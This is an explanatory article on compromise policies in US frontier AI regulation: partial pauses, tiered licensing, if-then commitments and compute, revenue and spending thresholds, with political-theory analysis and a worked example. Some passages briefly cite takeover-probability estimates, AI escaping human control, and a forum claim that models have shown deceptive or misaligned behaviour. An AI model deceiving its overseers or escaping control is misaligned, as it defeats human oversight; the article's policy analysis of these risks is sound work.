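# Compromise policies in frontier AI regulation: partial pauses, tiered licensing and staged thresholds

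## The dispute over catastrophic risk and the compromises on offer

Frontier AI regulation consists of existing and proposed laws that govern companies building the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The people who negotiate these laws disagree about their purpose. Some expect advanced AI to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless governments step in soon. Others think the technology is valuable, its hazards are manageable, and heavy rules would mainly help China. The rules they write together are mostly compromises, such as duties that apply only to large models, official approval for only some activities, and pauses that cover one kind of work or last a fixed number of weeks.

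A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, such as Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini or OpenAI's GPT series. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers usually identify these models by the computing power used to train them. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in the training run. Chip makers use almost the same abbreviation for operations per second, which measures speed. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. By this estimate, a model with one trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the 10^26 threshold in California's law. The leading models now take about 10^27, according to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는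 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean commentary on the American debate.

US bills define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will cause death or injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, quotes those two figures from a discussion draft by Anthropic. Many of the campaigners who want such laws are thinking of AI systems that permanently escape human control, or of human extinction, which would kill about eight orders of magnitude more people than the threshold of 50. The low threshold lets a senator who finds extinction far-fetched still vote for a bill to prevent AI-assisted bioweapons. But two people can also support the same bill on "catastrophic risk" with different events in mind.

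### Four disagreements

The AI Futures Project is a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its *How to pace the US frontier* supposes a 75 percent chance of "irreversible AI takeover" if companies go at full speed from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outclasses the best human experts. With a government limit on risk, set so that the US still stays ahead of China, the figure drops to around 40 percent. The group offers both figures "for the sake of example" and calls itself highly uncertain. It translates the 40 percent into a limit averaging roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies. Over eighteen months, or 54 company-months, that gives about a 42 percent chance of takeover (1 − 0.99^54). For comparison, the group cites US aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

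Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects the idea of a fixed probability of catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology, and that the right choices can make it "very small". The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Lifland (2026) makes a more specific objection in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project. He does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, which means getting a system far more capable than humans to reliably do what its makers intend. If he is right, a conscientious company with a few extra months would still be building something it cannot control.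 He and Amodei disagree mainly about the state of alignment science, more than about how diligent companies are.

People disagree at least as sharply about timing. The Forecasting Research Institute keeps a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. For its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, it asked them about artificial general intelligence under a demanding definition, which requires AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

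The AI Futures Project measures the time between AI milestones in months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines one milestone, the Automated Coder, as AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the project's illustration, AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a higher bar than the panel's, follows eighteen months later if development continues at full speed. The update slightly shortened the group's timelines, and Lifland already models the effect of rules that begin in January 2027.

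Both sets of forecasts are highly uncertain. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed the panel's earlier forecasts and traced roughly half of the variation to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty, so a median like 2050 comes from a very wide range. The same paper reports that the vast majority of the forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about. The AI Futures figures come from the group's own model and are also medians of wide distributions. One recent measurement supports the faster view. The evaluation organisation METR reported that Anthropic's systems were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI now helps to develop them, according to Business Standard. The gap between the forecasts makes it hard to choose a start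 date for a bill, since a duty that begins in 2030 looks early to a legislator who expects 2050 and too late to one who expects the dangerous period to come before the duty takes effect.

Delay has drawbacks too. President Trump describes AI as a race with China in which "you're going to have a winner, or you're going to have a loser", in a speech reported for NPR in McQue's *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (2026). Delay would also postpone any benefits of the technology, such as the new cures and abundant robotic labour that Fist and Khan mention in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. AI investment may reach 2.5 percent of US GDP next year, according to Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* for the Council on Foreign Relations, so a slowdown would financially hurt more than a few companies.

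The best available estimates suggest that the China argument is weaker than it sounds. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not train on the output of US models, copy proven methods or steal secrets. Following the US therefore saves China about seven months, so a US slowdown would slow China too. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the US has about nine times China's AI compute. These are single analysts' estimates, and ChinaTalk concedes that limits on compute or on automated research would use up a sizeable part of the lead. Lifland, however, thinks safety needs many years of slowdown, far more than the US lead allows, so China probably has to be part of the deal.

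The fourth disagreement is about who can be trusted to decide, and better forecasts would not end it. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, alleges that Anthropic's lobbyists are pressing Congress to start regulation at 10^25 FLOP. That is a hundredth of what leading models use, and Sacks says it would cover smaller rivals. OhmyNews repeats the allegation and argues that company heads should not set the standards for their own industry. The allegation is Sacks's own and he is an opponent, but the worry is an old one in regulation. Some also distrust the government. AI Futures Project warns that a regulator relying on subjective risk assessments could use them against a company it dislikes, whereas a uniform limit on compute applies to every company. Lifland would still give the government power to block dangerous models, arguing that leaving the decision to the companies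 is worse. The companies do not trust one another either. Martin compares their situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which none will slow down alone without some assurance that the others won't take advantage.

### Positions in December 2026

The AI Futures Project wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume (slowly) only if the talks fail. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes the group's longer plan, in which the two countries cooperate on a temporary halt to frontier research. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligence and to pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists.

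Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks for a slowdown under law. His outline of 30 November combines compulsory risk assessments and outside testing with a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, answered within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, with safeguards in place before each new threshold. The two proposals sound similar, but Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* identifies the difference that matters for legislation, which is that Anthropic would put the limits in a statute while OpenAI would have the laboratories agree them among themselves. OpenAI's essay names nobody to verify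 them.

Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, hold a middle position. They think the risk is uncertain and slowing down has significant drawbacks, so they recommend modest preparation now that would let the government slow automated AI research later if it had to. The Cato Institute and the Trump administration favor the lightest regulation. Cato's Londono wants light-touch rules that address core concerns without sacrificing innovation, and the administration has rolled back earlier federal policies and tried to stop states from writing their own.

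### Threshold, licence, partial pause

Three instruments recur in the proposals. The first is the threshold, a line above which duties begin. According to Business Standard, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In California, a large developer is a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained using more than 10^26 FLOP.

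A licence is permission that a company must have before it acts. A regulator might, for example, forbid the release of any model that can give serious help with a biological weapon until an approved tester has signed off on the safeguards. Under tiered licensing, the same company would not need permission to release a translation tool. Amodei's outline is similar. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models, and the government could block a release or even a training run.

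A partial pause halts some AI development, halts it only at some companies, or halts all of it for a set time. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that each AI company spend no more than 15 percent of its computing power on making models more capable. The company could use the rest to serve customers and do safety research, so it would keep earning revenue but release its next model later.

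Advocates often call this last kind of measure "pacing". AI Futures Project uses the word for controlling when AI above a given capability level gets built in a given jurisdiction. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026), a sympathetic critic, says that no one knows what pacing means in operation, so opponents attack proposals nobody has made and supporters promise benefits that would not follow. Fist and Khan report that more than 1,300 employees of US frontier companies have signed an open letter asking the government to help develop the tools for pacing. People who want a two-week halt and people who want a two-year halt could both sign that letter.

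### The November 2026 midterms

Until November, this was mostly a debate among specialists, companies and state legislatures. The midterm elections then gave Democrats both houses of Congress, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new members take their seats in January. In one exit poll, cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects for AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. This does not establish a mandate on catastrophic risk, because the question combined AI with data centres, which voters also object to over land and electricity bills. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most significant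 driver of the election result. He also cites polling on the narrower question of AI's pace, in which 67 percent of Americans said it is advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly.

The Democratic majorities are large enough to advance a bill but not to enact one alone. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, the procedure by which a minority can block a vote, so even a united Democratic caucus needs four Republicans. Trump can veto whatever passes. Overriding him takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, which on the present count means eleven Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House. Wiblin thinks an AI bill would probably get 60 Senate votes but not enough support to override a veto, unless its drafters weaken it until it does little. Londono welcomes the threat of a veto, arguing that a bill that has to get past Trump will have to be a light one.

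Some bargaining has begun. Representatives of both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members, Lau and colleagues report, while the Democrat Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the main bipartisan bill on the subject, and may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Wiblin expects the widest support for measures that have little to do with the argument over extinction, such as stopping China from stealing American models, and believes some could get 70 to 90 Senate votes. Sanders told McQue that he has not given up on persuading the president, saying "he changes his mind every day."

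## What people who disagree about the risk can agree on

Members of Congress can pass a law on frontier AI without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is, because they only have to agree on the law's text. Theorists of politics, law and economics have learned a good deal about how people with incompatible beliefs reach such agreements and what tends to go wrong afterwards.

*The Spirit of Compromise* (2012), a book about the US Congress by the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, defines a compromise as an agreement in which each side gives something up to improve on the status quo, and the other side has some say over what it gives up. A consensus needs no sacrifice, because the parties already want the same thing. A law against Chinese theft of American models comes close to consensus, since hardly anyone in Congress loses by voting for it. Amodei's outline, in which the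 government could block a training run, would require sacrifices both from people who want a pause and from people who want no new law.

The definition makes the status quo the benchmark. A campaigner who wants a two-year halt should therefore compare a weak bill with what happens if the bill fails, which may well be another Congress without federal rules, rather than with the halt.

Some deals are bad enough to refuse whatever the alternative. The philosopher Avishai Margalit, in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), accepts many unjust bargains for the sake of peace, but never one that sets up or maintains a regime of cruelty and humiliation. That exception concerns how a regime treats people, so it doesn't cover a bill that lets companies go on building superintelligence, though a campaigner who expects extinction may find such a bill just as unacceptable. A policy that carries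 too much risk is a different kind of wrong, which the campaigner still has to weigh against having no bill.

Whether a deal lasts depends partly on why the parties support it. John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), calls an arrangement a modus vivendi if the parties keep to it only because neither is strong enough to do better, as in a truce. When the balance of power shifts, the stronger party breaks it. In an overlapping consensus, each party supports the terms for reasons within its own moral outlook, and would go on supporting them even if it could impose its own terms. Rawls had the basic principles of a society in mind, and this is a demanding standard for an AI bill. A bill that passes in 2027 because Democrats hold both houses and a few Republicans want something in exchange would be a modus vivendi, and the next election could undo it.

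### Agreeing on the rule without the reason

*Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes a more modest kind of agreement, in which people accept the same rule or result while disagreeing about the theory behind it. Two legislators might vote to protect a species of bear, one because she thinks animals have rights and the other because tourists pay to see the bears. Sunstein was writing mainly about judges, who have to decide cases together without first settling their philosophical disagreements.

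California Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on regulating frontier models. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), briefly acknowledges that experts disagree about the probability of severe harm. Its main recommendations hardly depend on that probability: more disclosure by companies, protection for whistleblowers, evaluation by outsiders, and a system for reporting harmful incidents. A legislator who finds catastrophe far-fetched may want published safety tests so that customers can compare products, while a colleague who expects a catastrophe can support the same tests because they might give warning of it. But the report takes no position on any particular bill, and although it favors thresholds that officials can revise, it leaves the legislature to decide where to set them.

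Most agreements of this sort are about information, which takes little effort to provide. Agreement is harder to find on rules that would stop a company from doing something, because the burden of such a rule depends on how often it applies, and therefore on the probability that the parties dispute.

### Leaving a question for later

Negotiators who can't agree on a rule can often agree on who will make it and when. A bill settles a point if it states a rule and the parties stop contesting it. It defers a point if it leaves the decision to a later date, a test, another body or the interpretation of ambiguous wording.

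The best evidence on deferral comes from constitutions. In *Deciding not to decide*, Ginsburg and Dixon (2011) studied clauses that name a subject but leave a future legislature to fix the details "by law". They checked 981 national constitutions against 120 possible topics and found that 579 (59 percent) deferred at least one topic, and that these deferred nearly four on average.

They explain the habit of deferral by two kinds of cost. Decision costs are the time and trouble of reaching agreement, which rise when the parties mistrust each other, hide information or face a deadline. Error costs come from choosing a rule that turns out badly. Deferral lowers decision costs because it is easier to agree that the law should cover a subject than to agree on how. In Kenya, opponents and supporters of abortion rights both wanted rules on abortion but disagreed completely about their content, and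 each side could use the promise of future legislation to mobilise its supporters. Deferral also lowers error costs because a later legislature knows more and can correct its mistakes by an ordinary majority. South Africa's 1996 constitution left land redistribution largely to Parliament, and the government later changed who received land grants as evidence came in about which kinds of farming worked.

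Ginsburg and Dixon also found that constitutions with more of these clauses tend to last longer, even after adjusting for democracy, ethnic division and several other features of the country. The estimated effect is small (a hazard ratio of 0.95), and the correlation may exist because politicians who can leave a dispute open get on better than most.

Deferral has drawbacks even in constitutions. A later legislature may be too busy to settle the question, or may never get round to it, which leaves a gap in the law. A gap is more likely when a clause merely allows the legislature to act instead of requiring it to, because such a clause defers even the decision whether to have a rule. Ginsburg and Dixon note that drafters can set a time limit if they can estimate when the necessary information will arrive.

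For AI, people dispute that estimate. Deferral assumes that whoever decides later will know more and will still have time to act. If the dangerous period lasts only eighteen months, as in the AI Futures Project's illustration, a clause that gives an agency two years to write its rules could delay the decision until the period is over. Someone who doesn't expect the period to begin before 2050 would expect the same clause to do no harm and to lead to better rules.

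### Making the rule depend on what happens

Parties who disagree about the future can also use a contingent contract, which sets out what each will do under different outcomes and lets events determine which terms apply. *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can’t Agree on What Will Happen*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, explains how to write one. Each party describes the future it expects, then the parties negotiate terms for each of those futures and include both sets in the contract.

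Such contracts can also expose bluffing. In one of the programme's examples, a teenager promises to pay her phone bill from babysitting, and her parents add a condition that she'll work in the family business if she falls short. If she means what she says, she should have little reason to object. Similarly, a company that insists its next model can't help anyone build a weapon should have little objection to a rule for models that can. A refusal would be some evidence of bluffing, but not proof, because an honest company might still distrust the test.

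In AI policy these agreements are called if-then commitments. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model if they aren't. In the case Karnofsky works through in detail, the "if", which he calls a tripwire, is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He imagines this person as a college graduate with about $50,000, six months and no relevant expertise. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely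 to steal it. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even keep it.

Karnofsky calls this an "appealing compromise" between people who expect the capability soon and people who think it may never come. The first group expects it to bring important safeguards before long, while the second expects it to require little beyond some tests. Several AI companies have based their safety policies on the idea, and governments could make it compulsory.

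The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a rule with the same attraction. Companies could use AI in AI research only if the model had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. The rule would change little if models improve slowly, because a nine-month-old model would be nearly as useful for research as a new one, but it would slow development considerably if AI is rapidly improving itself. AI Futures Project therefore suggests that sceptics of rapid self-improvement "may be open to this policy", since they would expect it to have little effect. They would still have to accept auditors examining a company's use of AI and judging which of it counted as AI research.

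### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Person A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the next generation of models will be dangerous, and person B thinks the chance is 5 percent. They agree about everything else: a pause costs 100, a dangerous model released without a pause would cause 1,000 in damage, and a pause would prevent all of that damage.

If the pause is unconditional, B expects it to prevent 50 in damage (5 percent of 1,000) at a cost of 100, and votes no. A expects it to prevent 600 and votes yes.

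If the pause begins only when a perfect test finds the model dangerous, B expects a pause one time in twenty. B's expected cost is therefore 0.05 × 100 = 5, which is low enough to change B's vote. A is also better off than under the unconditional pause, because the policy doesn't hold back harmless models.

Real tests make mistakes. If this one flags 20 percent of harmless models, B's expected cost rises to 5 + (0.95 × 0.20 × 100) = 24. The last row of the table assumes the test also misses 20 percent of dangerous models.

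| Rule | Expected cost of pauses, according to B | Net gain, according to B | Net gain, according to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional pause | 100 | −50 | +500 |
| Pause after a perfect test | 5 | +45 | +540 |
| Pause after a test with 20% false alarms | 24 | +26 | +532 |
| The same test, also missing 20% of dangerous models | 23 | +17 | +424 |

Both sides prefer any of the three tests to no rule, but they weigh the tests' errors differently. Each extra percentage point of false alarms is a loss of 0.95 for B and only 0.40 for A, while each extra point of missed dangers is a loss of 5.4 for A and only 0.45 for B. A will therefore push for a test that triggers on slight evidence, and B for one that triggers only on overwhelming evidence. Their whole disagreement can continue as a technical argument about the pass mark, without either side mentioning the probability of catastrophe again.

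Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gives reasons to expect a high rate of false alarms. The decisive test would have amateurs try to make and release a real weapon with a model's help, which is out of the question, so evaluators mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails those is probably harmless, but one that passes may still be unable to guide anybody through the real work. The primer also describes leaving a buffer, so that safeguards apply when a model seems to be getting close to the tripwire. That is sensible if missed dangers are the main worry, but it causes more false alarms. Tests can also miss dangers, because a model that looks incapable may do better with different prompts or extra tools.

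Who interprets the test result also matters. After an alarm from the test with 20 percent false alarms, A is 88 percent sure that the model is dangerous (60/68). B's estimate rises only to 21 percent (5/24), so B thinks the alarm is probably false. B should still support the pause, because a 21 percent chance of losing 1,000 is worse than a certain loss of 100. A company that would bear the cost of the pause but very little of the damage doesn't have this reason to support it. The company will say that the alarm is probably false, which B also believes.

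The agreement also depends on the assumed damage. If B thought a dangerous model would do only 400 of damage, B would expect the rule with false alarms to save 20 and cost 24, and would vote no.

### When both sides agree for conflicting reasons

Welfare economics is built partly on the Pareto principle, which is that society should prefer one option to another if everybody does. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that the principle fails when people agree for reasons that contradict each other.

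Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing neighbour. One group in the poor country wants the bridge because it expects the flow of goods and people to end a way of life it considers backward. The rest love that way of life, and want the bridge because they expect too little traffic to change much. Everyone favours the bridge, but at least one group is badly wrong about its effects. Mongin thinks an international organisation shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to pay for it.

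The algebra is short. Let E be the event that traffic is heavy, and let an option produce outcome c if E happens and outcome c′ if it doesn't. The alternative produces the same outcomes the other way round. A person's expected gain from choosing the first option is

[P(E) − P(not E)] × [U(c) − U(c′)]

where P is that person's probability and U is how much the person values an outcome. Someone who thinks E likely and prefers c multiplies two positive numbers. Someone who thinks E unlikely and prefers c′ multiplies two negative ones. Both products are positive, so both people choose the first option, while disagreeing about the facts and about what they want.

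Agreement on if-then rules looks vulnerable because the worried party signs expecting the rule to apply soon, while the sceptic signs expecting it never to apply. *Speculative Contracts* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2005) proposes treating some contingent private contracts as bets between people with different beliefs, which may come from over-optimism. In its model, one party designs the terms to find out how optimistic the other is. An AI company that knows far more about its next model than legislators do would be well placed to design terms in the same way.

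Mongin himself offers one reply by separating the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the idea that laws are legitimate because they come from the people or their representatives. An election is still valid when voters choose a president for incompatible reasons. He says spurious unanimity is probably a problem for democracy too, but not one that calls democratic sovereignty into question. An AI law that passes with both camps' votes is therefore legitimate, but its supporters can't cite the breadth of the coalition as proof that the law is wise.

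Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) give designers a more useful reply in *No‐Betting‐Pareto Dominance*. They agree that a trade based on incompatible beliefs may show only that somebody is mistaken, and they add a test. A deal passes if there is a single set of probabilities under which every party would expect to benefit, even if nobody actually holds those probabilities.

The triggered pause in the worked example passes this test. With a 20 percent false alarm rate, the net gain at a shared probability p is 920p − 20, which is positive for any p above about 2 percent. A and B would each still want the rule if both believed 5 percent or both believed 60 percent, so they can both be right to sign even though they disagree about how valuable it is.

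A small change to the invented example produces a deal that fails. Suppose B is now a company that would bear the pause but none of the damage, and it will accept the trigger only in exchange for preemption, a federal law that stops the states from regulating frontier AI. Preemption is worth 30 to the company, and A values the state laws it would lose at 150. The company, which estimates the risk at 5 percent, expects to lose 24 to pauses and gain 30 from preemption. A, which estimates it at 60 percent, expects to gain 532 from the trigger and lose 150, so both sign. But the company comes out ahead only if the true chance is below 12.5 percent, and A only if it is above about 18.5 percent, so the deal is bad for at least one of them whatever the true chance is.

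The same test applies to the nine-month rule. Some sceptics would want AI research slowed down if self-improvement turned out to be rapid. For them the rule passes, because it would restrict little if they are right and offer some protection if they are wrong. Others support it only because they are sure it won't affect them, and would oppose it as soon as it did.

Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the test may be too narrow for people who don't have firm probabilities. Hardly anyone has firm probabilities about AI catastrophe. Mongin doubts that agreement on probabilities is enough, because people may hold private information. In his example, two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains very few white ones, and a third person asks them how likely it is that they have drawn an even number of white balls in total. Each has drawn a white ball, assumes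 the other hasn't, and says that an even number is unlikely. An observer who hears both answers can work out that they have drawn two white balls, so the total is certainly even. If the two people hear each other's answers, they correct themselves. AI companies that each know about a worrying test result, and each think theirs is a fluke, could be in a similar position. This is a good argument for making them share incident reports before Congress bargains over triggers.

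It also matters how much damage the mistaken party does before anyone finds out. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary, illustrates spurious unanimity with two sides who agree to go to war because both are confident. One of them discovers its mistake only through the war itself. Under an if-then rule, a sceptic who is right has accepted some testing and perhaps a false alarm, while one who is wrong has safeguards in place, provided that the test works and people obey the result.

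### Four questions for any compromise

The first question is whether anyone can observe the trigger. A date is easy to observe, and so, fairly reliably, is the amount of computing power in a training run, but whether a model is "dangerous" is not. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines commitments that people might have written in 2020, such as pausing if an AI "exhibits what looks like deceptive or misaligned behavior". It claims that AI models have since done, or nearly done, everything on its list, so companies should pause. The writer chose the triggers after seeing what happened, but wording as loose as "looks like" would let a company claim just as easily that nothing on the list has happened yet.

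A and B in the worked example must also settle who decides whether the trigger has been met, and each would give up a good deal to choose that person. Legislators can also misjudge who will hold a power they create. Ginsburg and Dixon recount that Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party pressed for limits on the president in the 1990s because it expected to do better in parliamentary elections. It won the presidency in 2000 and had to govern under those limits. Democrats who want a federal agency to judge frontier models in 2027 would be giving that job to Trump's appointees.

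The effect of a delayed decision depends on the default rule. A missing test, an unfilled post or a lawsuit lets a company proceed if it may go ahead until a regulator objects, but amounts to a pause if the company needs approval first. AI Futures Project raises the problem of delay about its own favoured milestone, the Automated Coder, because AI may already have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agrees that it has reached this one. The Program on Negotiation's *Contingent contract* page claims that contingent contracts enforce themselves because the parties needn't meet again when something unexpected happens. That is true of a contract that depends on a share price, but the parties will have to meet again if the contract depends on an evaluation of a biology model.

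The last question is whether the losers stop contesting the rule. The US Constitution barred Congress for twenty years from banning the import of slaves. Ginsburg and Dixon cite historians who think that southern delegates accepted this, and let Congress regulate commerce by a simple majority, because they expected population growth in the southwest to give them control before the twenty years ended. The population grew in the northwest instead. The two sides had agreed on a date while each expected to be the stronger one by then, and the slaves, who had most at stake, had no say. Dixon and Issacharoff (2016), in *Living to Fight Another Day*, find that courts in Germany, India, Colombia and Indonesia have used deferral successfully, but warn that under the wrong conditions it only postpones an inevitable conflict. A company that accepts a triggered pause because it is sure the pause will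 never be triggered has most reason to contest the rule if it is.

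## Setting the thresholds that trigger duties

A frontier AI law has to identify the companies it covers, and drafters can choose from four kinds of test: the computing power used to develop a model, the company's finances, the total size of its AI research, and what the model can do. None of these measures the chance of a catastrophe. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which polled 166 experts, says it is still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate or how to set them.

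### Training compute

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the first compute threshold to take effect, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. President Trump revoked the order, but other laws still use compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk big enough to affect public safety or the whole European market. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP.

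The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, enforced with compute limits. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the main argument for using compute as a trigger. Nobody knows what a model can do until after training, when it may be too late, but a company can estimate the compute beforehand. Inspectors could also check the figure by monitoring the chips. Without inspectors, a regulator depends largely on the company's own records, because the public often can't tell how much compute a model took.

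Training compute is hard to count. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, lists some awkward cases, such as a run that crashes and restarts from a saved copy, or a model that goes on learning after release. A company near the threshold can choose whichever interpretation helps it. Suppose it uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP on training and fine-tuning, and another 2 × 10^25 to generate synthetic training text. The preamble to the EU Act includes data generation, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26. California's definition mentions the original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", but not data generation. The company could therefore report 9 × 10^25 to California and argue that it has no frontier model.

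Training compute also leaves out the computing power a model uses to answer. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem before replying and does better when it has more time to do so. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding, although its training almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP.

A compute trigger can impose duties before anyone has evidence of harm, which is why it appeals to people who fear dangers that appear during training and why sceptics dislike it. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that no research has found models above 10^26 FLOP to be especially dangerous. Supporters of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, mostly defended that threshold as a rough way to identify the next generation of models.

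The choice of number can matter more than the choice of unit. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold, and would require approval and monitoring from 10^22. People could keep using older models but could not modify them with more than 10^23 FLOP. According to the draft, a 10^22 run would take about a week on sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, so hobbyists wouldn't break the rule by accident. On the same chips, a 10^24 run would take about two years. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025.

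Other treaty proposals use similar limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes two of them. Miotti and Wasil would allow only a multinational consortium to build models above 10^24 FLOP, and Bilge would prohibit development above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP until adequate controls exist. MIRI admits that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and argues that the right response is to brake hard. This argument will not persuade anyone who doubts that the danger exists.

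### Revenue and cost

California adds a revenue threshold. A frontier developer counts as "large" if its revenue in the previous calendar year, combined with that of its affiliates, passes $500 million, according to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's archive of AI laws. Revenue measures a company's ability to pay for compliance, and accountants already check it. Including affiliates' revenue prevents a company from avoiding the duties simply by moving its sales to a subsidiary.

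A revenue test can miss a start-up funded by investors, however, because it may have almost no revenue, and one whose sales rise suddenly does not become "large" until the following January. SB 1047, as amended, instead covered only models trained with at least $100 million worth of computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that the amendment responded to critics who expected cheaper chips to bring ordinary models under the bill. A cost test would cover the well-funded start-up even if it had little revenue. It also loosens over time without a vote, because $100 million buys more computation each year.

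Financial thresholds appeal to people who worry that regulation will crush small companies or protect big ones from competition, but not to those who expect a small laboratory to build a dangerous model. The findings in SB 53 state that smaller companies, or companies behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

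### The company as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer rather than the model. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that the United States has five to ten companies at the frontier.

One argument for regulating companies rather than models is that many hazards don't belong to any particular model. A company might fail to protect a powerful algorithm from foreign spies, employ a saboteur, or quietly abolish its internal safety committee. A law that applies to the company can deal with all of these. It can also require disclosures at regular intervals, which avoids arguments about when an update becomes a new model.

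A regulator could check the spending in the company's accounts, although somebody would have to decide which projects count as advanced AI. The obvious way to evade the test is to split the research among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that a split would be easy to notice with so few firms at the frontier. If dangerous models became so cheap that a small laboratory could build one that helps with a biological weapon, a $1 billion threshold would not cover that laboratory, and they say they have no very good solution to this.

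The two writers say they may disagree about how strict the rules should be. Their trigger determines who is covered but leaves almost everything else to be decided later, so it is compatible with anything from annual disclosures to the close supervision of a nuclear plant. It suits people who are unsure about the risk and want the government to learn more. SB 53 partly follows this approach. Whether a company is covered depends on a model, but the large covered companies must then describe their security, internal governance and use of their own models.

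### Three invented developers

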